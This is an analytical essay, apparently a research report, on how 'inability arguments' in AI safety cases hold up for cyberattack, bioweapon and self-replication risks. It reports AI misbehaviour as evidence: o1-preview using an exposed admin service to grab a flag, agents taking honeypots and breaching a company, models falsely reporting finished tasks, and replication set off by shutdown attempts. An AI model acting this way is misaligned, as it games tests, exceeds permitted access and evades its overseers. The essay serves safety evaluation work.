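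To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues let developers test only the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. A system that fails at these is unlikely to pose a serious risk through the harder ones. This shortcut depends on machines and people finding roughly the same capabilities difficult, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) cautions that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

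Goemans and colleagues name spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim) and writing malware as methods of causing cyber harm besides exploiting software flaws, so their requirement is already a disjunction, drawn up in advance. An evaluator who tests only the ability to exploit flaws and then draws a conclusion about cyber risk in general is making the stronger claim that all cyber harm depends on those flaws.

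Goemans and colleagues also have to show that their list is complete. One of their completeness claims is true by logic alone, because they divide all attacks into conventional and novel ones. "Conventional or novel" excludes no attack, just as "developed or not urbanised" excludes no case in the interwar data. The difficulty is with the novel attacks, which nobody can list or test for beforehand. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the system offline, rather than on showing that the model is incapable of them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than a developer can respond. In 2024 they could add that no language model had yet led to a novel kind of attack.

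Later evaluations contain versions of both premises. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) selects 50 CTF challenges by the "bottleneck" that each one tests. A bottleneck, in the ordinary sense, is something every attack has to pass through, so the word implies a necessity premise. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) focuses on the absence premise. OpenAI published the weights of both models, so it trained a version specifically on hacking challenges, as an attacker with the weights might do. That version still fell short of the level OpenAI calls High. The result is good evidence about the skills those challenges test, but it provides little evidence about a route they leave out.

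### What happened in the o1 exercise

OpenAI (2024) reported the unintended solution in its *o1 System Card*, the safety report for the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The company tested both models on more than a hundred capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high-school, college and professional level. An in-house expert judged that each college and professional challenge needed "non-trivial exploitation", such as a chain of two or more steps that the model could not copy from a textbook. Each judgement was a claim that such exploitation was necessary to solve that particular challenge.

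Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. OpenAI attributed the higher score at professional level than at college level to the professional set being much larger and more varied. It rated both models "Low" for cyber risk because it judged that neither did enough to advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. OpenAI also noted that most of the two models' solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, the organisers had built a challenge around an advanced programming technique, and the model solved it with a simple one. Most of the successes were therefore deviant in a mild sense, because the models did not use the intended method.

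The exercise that drew attention called for finding and exploiting a flaw in software on a separate machine, but that machine never started because of a bug in OpenAI's test setup. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training investigated the problem, found an administrative service that was accessible by mistake, and used it to get the flag.

OpenAI classed this as "reward hacking", meaning that the model met the stated goal in a way the designers had not wanted. It described the behaviour as benign and close to ordinary troubleshooting, and said that the security of its setup had never depended on that barrier. It also saw elements of power-seeking, because the model gathered more access when its goal proved impossible and then used that access. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that the finished o1 had not shown this behaviour on its cyber tasks.

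### An invalid test, a substitute route or a broader capability

A developer could answer that the exercise was broken and the result should not count. It should not count as a measure of skill at exploiting flaws, because no target was running, so finding the flag is no evidence of whether the model could have attacked one. Automatic scoring does not catch this error. The 2025 framework, for example, counted a success whenever the flag appeared in a command, in its output or in the model's answer, however the model had obtained it. The problem is also widespread, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

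But a result that is invalid as a measurement of one skill can still be evidence about harm if the route exists outside the faulty test, and it does. AISI had frontier models search its own research platform for misconfigurations, which are mistakes in how a system is set up rather than errors in its code. For less than £150, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. Real networks contain mistakes of this kind, and an attacker who finds one has no reason to ignore it just because the owner left it there by accident.

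Evaluators can check a suspected invalid result by repeating the test under the right conditions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI had to do this in 2026, when its model GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours and investigators then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours, so the missing protections did not account for its success. The same check would be less helpful for the o1 exercise, because repairing the machine would restore the original challenge and the model would probably attempt that instead. To measure the model's skill with misconfigurations, evaluators would have to build an exercise that contains one on purpose.

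OpenAI later built something similar, prompted by a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks alongside "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the honeypots in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These tests measure whether a model takes a shortcut, and a model that doesn't take one may still be able to. For the same reason, the finished o1's good behaviour is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

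If the result does count, the developer might accept that the model took a substitute route. On a narrow definition, exploiting a flaw means making a program do something its programmers did not intend. The administrative service in the o1 exercise worked as intended, and the mistake was in who could reach it. On that definition, the model succeeded without the required skill, so the necessity premise was false for this kind of task. The claim then becomes "exploits software flaws or finds misconfigurations". The CTF scores give this reading some support, because the model could solve almost none of the harder challenges by the intended means but still completed this exercise.

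Alternatively, the two skills might be one skill under a broader description. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), CTF challenges require a model to find and exploit "weaknesses" in a target, and a misconfiguration is a weakness. AISI's engineers also noted that the attack on their own platform took five separate steps, and that AISI's larger exercises test a similar chaining of steps. The challenge that o1-preview solved with a simpler programming technique fits the broader description even better, because the model still exploited a flaw, only more easily than the organisers expected.

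"Finds and exploits weaknesses" is a reasonable unifying factor, provided that evaluators can recognise a weakness before anyone has used it. If a weakness is whatever let the attacker in, every break-in uses one by definition and the claim rules out nothing. The two readings also differ empirically. One test can stand in for both skills if models that are good at exploiting code are equally good at spotting misconfigurations; otherwise, the evaluator needs two tests. A single episode is weak evidence, but it favours testing both, as does OpenAI's broader observation about shortcuts. Whichever description the developer prefers, a low score on exploiting software flaws no longer supports the absence premise by itself.

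### An invented example with 200 runs

An invented example shows the drawbacks of each response. Suppose evaluators run agents on practice networks 200 times, and 40 runs succeed. From the logs, they find that agents wrote a working exploit in 60 runs, 39 of which succeeded. In the other successful run, the agent wrote no exploit and got in through a misconfiguration, so the evaluators add "finds misconfigurations" to their claim. Somebody then suggests that an agent might get in just by following a manual, so the evaluators add "reads documentation" too.

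| Claimed requirement | Runs that meet it | Successes that meet it | Consistency | Coverage | RoN | Runs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes exploits | 60 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 140 |
| Writes exploits or finds misconfigurations | 90 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 110 |
| Writes exploits, finds misconfigurations or reads documentation | 190 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 10 |

The last column gives the number of runs that, according to the claim, could not succeed. This number falls from 140 to 110 to 10, while consistency rises slightly and then stays at 1.

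Exploit-writing alone already counts as necessary by the usual cut-off of 0.9. Social scientists might leave the claim there, but a single success without the capability matters more when the claim is meant to exclude serious harm. Adding misconfigurations covers that success but makes the claim moderately weaker. Thirty more runs now meet the requirement, including 29 failures that the old claim correctly ruled out. Adding documentation brings in another 100 runs, all of them failures. Since it covers no additional success, it is redundant in Baumgartner's sense and the evaluators should remove it.

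If the evaluators had instead thrown out the odd success as an invalid test, they would have 199 runs and 39 successes. Exploit-writing would then have a consistency of 1, a coverage of 0.65 and a RoN of 0.87, and the claim would rule out 139 runs. Because this is the easiest repair, there is good reason to demand independent evidence that the test was invalid. If the evaluators decide instead that exploits and misconfigurations are both "weaknesses", the figures are the same as in the second row of the table, because only the name has changed.

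A developer also wants to know how often systems succeed when they lack what the claim requires. One of the 140 runs without exploit-writing succeeded (0.7%), as did none of the 110 runs ruled out by the two-item list and none of the ten ruled out by the three-item list. If the runs are independent, the highest success rates compatible with these results at 95% confidence are about 3.3%, 2.7% and 26%, respectively. Because the three-item list ruled out only ten runs, systems lacking all three items could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

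Even the 2.7% is too favourable, because the evaluators chose "finds misconfigurations" to cover the one exception, so the two-item list was certain to have no exceptions in these 200 runs. They would need fresh runs to test the list. They would also need to separate what an agent did in one run from what it can do, since an agent may be able to find a misconfiguration but not look for one.

### Cyber inability arguments in late 2026

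In 2024, the weak point of a cyber inability argument was the necessity premise, because models did badly on the tests but it was unclear whether the tests covered every route. For the strongest models of late 2026, the premise that they lack the tested capabilities fails.

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of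 ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A safety case that relied on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks.

OpenAI reached its own conclusion over the summer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which the company published on 7 August, announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

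- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

To argue that a model is below Critical, a developer must show that it meets neither condition. OpenAI's evidence for Astra was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Under the original claim, serious cyber harm requires this capability.

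Irregular's external evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports a 39% success rate for Astra on one set of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, Elite.

On 1 December, AISI added evidence from a range called Zero Energy. Its earlier ranges contained vulnerabilities that the designers had arranged into a chain of attack. Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building, has stronger defences and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts were 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would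 solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The necessity premise matters less on a range without a planned route, because evaluators measure whether the model reaches the goal by any means and don't have to guess which skills an attack needs. The method is also relevant to the category that Goemans and colleagues left to monitoring. AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, and had seen nothing similar on its earlier ranges.

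Zero Energy had a fault much like the one in the o1 exercise. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to reach by breaking in, though they still had no passwords. AISI kept the result but narrowed the claim, treating the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold inside the network. It plans a new version with separate starting points inside and outside. The models also had an easier task because AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no human defenders were watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

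These qualifications limit what the range results show about real attacks, but they do not restore the inability argument. OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests did not depend on AISI's router. If serious cyber harm requires exploiting software flaws, Astra can do that. Astra also meets any requirement that includes exploiting flaws as one of several alternatives, such as finding misconfigurations. If exploiting flaws is not necessary for serious harm, showing that a model cannot do it would not show that the model is safe.

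A developer could base a new necessity premise on something harder, such as getting past an alert security team. Haigh noted that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could do this, and since no such team took part, they are no evidence against it either. Not every serious attack requires getting past such a team. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports.

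Without an inability argument, OpenAI has to justify releasing Astra on other grounds. It relies on training Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within its authorised scope, on monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and on restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, these are arguments from control and trustworthiness.

Inability arguments are still possible for weaker models, including many whose weights anyone can download. They matter most for these downloadable models, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own machines. But the arguments may not hold for long. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match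 the latest jumps in capability. Haigh expects that during 2027 open models will reach the capability seen in Zero Energy.

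## Laboratory skill as a requirement for biological weapons

People who doubt that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons often appeal to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job or working beside someone who can do it, and cannot learn from a text. If a weapon requires such skill, an amateur with only a chatbot will fail, however much biology the chatbot can explain. A developer can therefore concede that a model answers biology questions very well and still argue that it is safe. The necessity premise of this argument is that the weapon requires hands-on skill, and the absence premise is that the amateur lacks this skill and the model can't make up for it.

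### The evidence from past weapons programmes

Much of the historical support for the necessity premise comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that a programme can have the information and expertise for a weapon and still fail, because success also depends on how it organises and manages its people. Secrecy makes failure more likely by restricting how knowledge spreads. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes, of which only the American and Soviet ones produced working weapons. The other three were run by Iraq, apartheid South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which by her figures spent six years and about $10 million on its attempt.

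The three failures support the necessity premise less than they seem to. They show that money and materials are not enough, but only a success can contradict a claim about what success requires. The book describes only two successes, both in large state programmes with many trained scientists. These successes are weak evidence of what a small group would need.

A comparison within the Soviet programme is better evidence. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a plant in Kazakhstan whose staff could not produce a weapon even with extensive written protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from Russia came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of experiments.

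The staff had the documents before and after the visit, so the case is good evidence that the documents alone were not enough. It also counts against the simplest version of the necessity premise, because the staff succeeded with the help of skill they did not have themselves. A paper protocol cannot answer questions, so the case doesn't show how the staff would have done with a chatbot.

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a chatbot would not have been enough, because someone without basic skill cannot tell whether its answers are right, and even correct instructions do not give anyone manual skill. She also distinguishes several forms of tacit knowledge and argues that replicating past work requires all of them. A scientist has personal skill, which may be partly unconscious. A team has communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. An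 organisation's working habits contain more.

If she is right, the requirement is a conjunction, and a developer only has to point out that a lone amateur has no team. However, her evidence comes mainly from programmes with large teams, and a less ambitious weapon might not depend on a team's knowledge.

### What counts as a weapon

Reviewers of Ouagrham-Gormley's book questioned which weapons her argument covers. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never makes clear what counts as a successful programme. She counts the South African programme as a failure, although it achieved its main assigned task of making weapons for assassinations. Hymans also cited a 1979 accidental release from a Soviet facility. He thought it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards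 the town, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the weapon to the late 1980s.

Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote in the book defines an effective weapon as one that "can produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination". By that definition, the agent released in 1979 was not yet a weapon, because the programme was still developing it. She had left out an attack in Oregon by followers of the religious leader Rajneesh for a similar reason, since it was crude and meant to contaminate a small area.

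The definition was in print before the objections, so she did not invent it to rescue her claim. It still limits how a developer can use her history. The Oregon attack is not a deviant success if the harm in question is a mass-casualty weapon, because that outcome never occurred. But if the harm is any deliberate attack with a biological agent, the outcome did occur, and probably with much less skill, since the reviewer Philip Egert called the effort "primitive". A developer who relies on her work has to define the harm as she does and find another argument for smaller attacks.

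Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table comparing all five programmes on every factor, as a first step towards identifying necessary and sufficient conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley liked the idea but feared it would oversimplify, because the factors interact in complex ways. Without such a table, it is hard to see which features the two successful programmes shared and which of those were necessary.

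### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist without scientific training who used information from the internet to make explosives and build a bomb in 2011. They also review earlier efforts to write down how to produce certain viruses, and report conversations in which three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus in the laboratory. The abstract of an earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), mentions "cases" of people who succeeded without formal expertise, but the paper gives only Breivik as an example.

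Breivik built a bomb, not a biological weapon, so his case is not a deviant success in the strict sense. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Breivik's manifesto advocated biological weapons, but that no evidence emerged that he could make one. His case bears on the necessity premise only through a comparison of difficulty. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND report, Brent and McKelvey assert that Breivik's work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They reason that if an untrained person can do the harder job, untrained people should be able to do the easier one.

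Complexity may be the wrong thing to compare, though, because a job with many difficult steps can be easier to describe in words than a simpler job that depends on a manual skill nobody can explain. In her reply in the Eden and colleagues roundtable, Ouagrham-Gormley also stressed that biological weapons depend on fragile living organisms, which create problems that other weapons do not. Even if Brent and McKelvey are right about the laboratory work, that work is only one stage in making a weapon as she defines it.

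Breivik had no formal training, but he probably had the relevant skill by the time he succeeded. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes him choosing between alternatives to suit his circumstances and repeatedly working out what had gone wrong, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge. A defender of the necessity premise can therefore say that he had the capability and that his lack of credentials hid it. This saves the premise but makes it less reassuring, because if a determined person can learn the skill alone from the internet and practice, evidence that someone lacks it today is a poor guide to what they could do in a year.

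The rest of the evidence in the RAND report consists of written records, which show that people can put many of the steps into words, and conversations, which show that models can pass such guidance on. None of this evidence is a deviant success, because none of it shows an untrained person carrying out the steps.

The conversations also concerned a known virus, for which a model can draw on what scientists have already written. It would have much less to draw on for a new weapon. The Soviet programme's history suggests that this difference matters. By Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the programme made weapons from known agents but spent its last two decades failing to make any from genetically engineered ones, despite a vast expansion of its facilities. Written guidance might therefore replace skill for a known weapon but not for a new one, so a developer should make a separate inability argument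 for each.

### Own skill, guidance or help from others

If we take both the history and the challenge seriously, the claim becomes a disjunction. A biological weapon requires the maker's own skill, written guidance good enough to replace it, or skilled help from other people. The plant in Kazakhstan is an example of skilled help. Brent and McKelvey argue that written guidance can be enough.

"Access to working know-how" is an obvious name for what the three have in common, but it rules nothing out if it means whatever turns out to be enough. "Weakness" in the hacking exercise and "good enough to replace it" have the same problem.

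Evaluators can avoid this by defining the factor without mentioning the weapon. They might say that people have working know-how if they can complete safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, and correct their own mistakes, with the help and materials available to them. An evaluator can test for this before any harm is done. The definition also helps identify routes that the list leaves out, such as video. The New Atlantis (2011) describes a scientific journal that has published recordings of experimental techniques since 2006 to show details that writing cannot capture. A video may convey part of what a helper in the room would, although it is neither written guidance nor in-person help.

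"Tacit knowledge" would be a worse unifying factor, because the two sides mean different things by it. Under the RAND definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can put it into words. Anything a chatbot teaches in words was therefore never tacit, and the only open question is how much knowledge words cannot convey. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge narrowly, as a set of tips that a better tool could record. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a paper on science studies and public policy, argues that the existing concepts of tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing the threat.

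The two sides also disagree about whether guidance belongs on the list. If guidance helps only people who already have basic skill, as Ouagrham-Gormley believes, then it does not by itself give anyone working know-how, so it is not a SUIN condition and should be removed from the list. In that case, a novice with an excellent chatbot would still lack the know-how the weapon requires. Brent and McKelvey believe that current models can already guide a motivated user. Experiments could help resolve this empirical disagreement.

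Testing a chatbot cannot establish whether its user has help from a trained virologist, because skilled help is not a property of the model. A developer can still make the narrower claim that the model does not give working know-how to people who have neither the skill nor a skilled helper. Whether dangerous people can find such helpers depends on factors outside the developer's control. Ouagrham-Gormley's work, which is evidence about secrecy rather than AI, gives some grounds for optimism, since covert programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

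### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of this general kind.

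Questions about failed experiments come closer to testing practical skill than a textbook exam does. But a model that answers them has only described a solution, and the dispute is about whether a novice can use that description. A high score also isn't a requirement for doing laboratory work, since experts who presumably can do it answer four out of five questions wrongly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* itself treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

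### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help people with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

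The design comes close to isolating guidance from the other two items on the list. Participants began with almost no skill and received training only in laboratory safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models. To keep participants from getting human help, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post.

The five tasks modelled parts of the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to a model might therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

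Other results suggested that models might help. In the core task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is also plausible.

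The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference on the main endpoint is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

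The five people who succeeded in the internet group are more direct evidence than Breivik that formal training is unnecessary for this kind of laboratory work. They had no teacher and no authorised access to a language model. But they too succeeded at an easier task than making a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. Like Breivik, the participants had weeks to practise, so they may have acquired the skill along the way.

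The results also show why "has access to guidance" would be a useless requirement. All 153 participants had access, and nine completed the core tasks. As a necessary condition for success, access has a consistency of 1, a coverage of 0.06 and an RoN of 0. A requirement about guidance could distinguish the people likely to succeed from the rest only if it specified a standard for the guidance beforehand.

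Even a much larger trial of this design would not settle whether guidance can replace skill, because it compares two kinds of guidance. Both groups could watch instructional videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Testing this would require a third group of trained people, or of novices working beside an expert. If novices with a model did about as well as that group, guidance would have replaced the skill, at least for those tasks, while a much worse result would give real support to the necessity premise.

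The results also may not apply to newer models. In the task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that guidance is little use to people who cannot check it. But a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, so the same novice might succeed with it without getting better at checking them. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

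## Self-replication and routes listed in advance

In the hacking exercise, "finds misconfigurations" became a candidate requirement only after a model had succeeded that way. Evaluators of AI self-replication instead began by asking what a system would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. They listed the alternatives, then tested models against them. Since no model had yet spread this way, the evaluators could not have chosen the alternatives to explain a success, but a list made in advance can still be incomplete.

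### The structure of RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is a set of tests for the skills that such replication would take. AISI derived them with a modified form of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a system can fail. They put the failure at the top of a diagram and break it down into the events that could produce it, joined by "and" or "or". With replication at the top, AISI arrived at four required capabilities:

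- Weights (W): the system can extract its own weights from a controlled environment.
- Resources (R): it can get the money or compute that new copies need.
- Deployment (D): it can install itself on new machines.
- Persistence (P): it can keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control for extended periods.

"And" joins the four capabilities, and the "or" between money and compute sits inside one of them:

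replicates in the wild → W ∧ R ∧ D ∧ P

R ↔ (money ∨ compute)

Money and compute are therefore SUIN conditions, and the unifying factor is "resources", which also covers routes not on the list, such as a person lending the system a machine. Resources are necessary for replication but not sufficient, and AISI says that even success on every component would not guarantee replication from start to finish.

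An inability argument succeeds if it rules out any one of the four capabilities, though ruling out R requires showing that the model can obtain neither money nor compute. AISI describes the inference as "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". This inference is right for the four capabilities but does not always hold for individual tasks, because failing a task blocks replication only if every route depends on it.

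AISI tested seven leading models on 20 evaluations. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. No model could do everything on the list. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and above 50% on the hardest versions of nine of them. Models got credit for a task if they succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

Every model failed the "Know Your Customer" check, a simplified version of the identity checks that financial firms run. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system "without human enablers". This makes some ways of getting money harder, but it doesn't rule out R, because the same models were good at using compute providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI also expected scores on the identity check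 to rise substantially as image generation improved.

Some failures were not evidence of inability. AISI found that some models reported finishing tasks without doing anything, and others refused after identifying the environment as simulated.

Allowing ten attempts also matters a lot when a system must pass several stages. A model with a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts succeeds in about 7% of single attempts. If all four components were that hard, a system would get through them about 6% of the time with ten tries at each, but only about twice in 100,000 with one try at each. How many tries a system gets depends partly on whether anyone notices the failures.

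### Average scores and the weakest component

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

An average like this says little about whether a system can replicate, because it ignores the "ands" and "ors". The fuzzy-set rules from QCA respect them, taking the lowest score for "and" and the highest for "or". Here are two invented systems:

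| | W | Money | Compute | D | P | Average | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

System B has the better average but cannot replicate because it can't persist. System A cannot get money but doesn't need it to replicate. Real models in 2025 looked more like B. According to AISI, the strongest models were best at obtaining compute and money but still struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

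AISI adds that its tests are simplified versions of the real actions, which a system would have to complete in sequence and undetected. It judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. That judgement is more than a year old, and experiments from 2026 have tested several of the steps together.

### Which obstacles are decisive

An obstacle is decisive for an inability argument only if every route includes it. A system can get compute without passing the identity check, so failing that check is not decisive. Failing at persistence would be decisive under AISI's breakdown, which lists no alternative to it.

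METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, named the wider scenario "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as involving autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. These correspond to R and P. Reliably preventing either one would therefore be enough to stop the scenario, however the agents had obtained their weights.

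METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a more general obstacle, the limited length of the tasks the model can complete. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This estimate was in line with the existing trend, and METR had already found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to rogue replication. It therefore judged that the new model also posed a low risk of rogue replication.

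Such an argument needs a threshold of general ability below which a system cannot replicate itself. It doesn't need a complete list of routes, because a system that cannot sustain long tasks will presumably fail on all of them. The threshold depends on how much of the work somebody has already done for the system, as two sets of experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai illustrate.

### The Fudan experiments

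Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves. Each model was connected to a program that let it run commands on a computer, and started in a folder that held its weights, its code and the scripts for starting them. The researchers told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene again. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end, with its own model process and its own agent program.

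Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. With so few trials, the underlying rates could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and from 19% to 81% for Llama. Some of Llama's failures were basic. It did not always plan for the running model that a copy needs, and it sometimes started a dummy server instead.

These trials support a much smaller claim than the one in the title. The researchers supplied the weights and the computer, so the models didn't have to obtain either, and nobody tested whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them. In RepliBench's terms, the trials covered part of D. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that other threat models require a system to earn money and obtain hardware, and they leave those to future work. For their demonstration of "shutdown avoidance", they had added code that told the system to replicate whenever someone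 tried to shut it down.

Whether the 2024 result counts as replication depends on the definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a system to copy itself "onto other machines or clusters", which would exclude a second copy on the same device. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also require the ability to persist, and found significant obstacles to it in the models they tested.

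The Fudan group's next paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025), addressed part of this criticism. It tested 32 systems, each of which had to log in to a separate virtual machine and set up a copy of itself there. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

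Success still correlated with a model's score on a general benchmark (r = 0.69), and no system below a certain score succeeded, which gives some support to METR's approach. But a small model could pass this threshold because the task was easier than replication in the wild. Pan and colleagues count logging in as "resource acquisition", although their instructions included the login details. Air and colleagues also point out that the agents had direct access to the target machine.

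### Weights that are already at hand

Suppose someone claims that a system can replicate only if it can obtain protected weights. The Fudan trials are deviant successes against this claim, because the models copied themselves without bypassing any protection. They are not deviant successes against the claim about replication in the wild, because no replication in the wild occurred.

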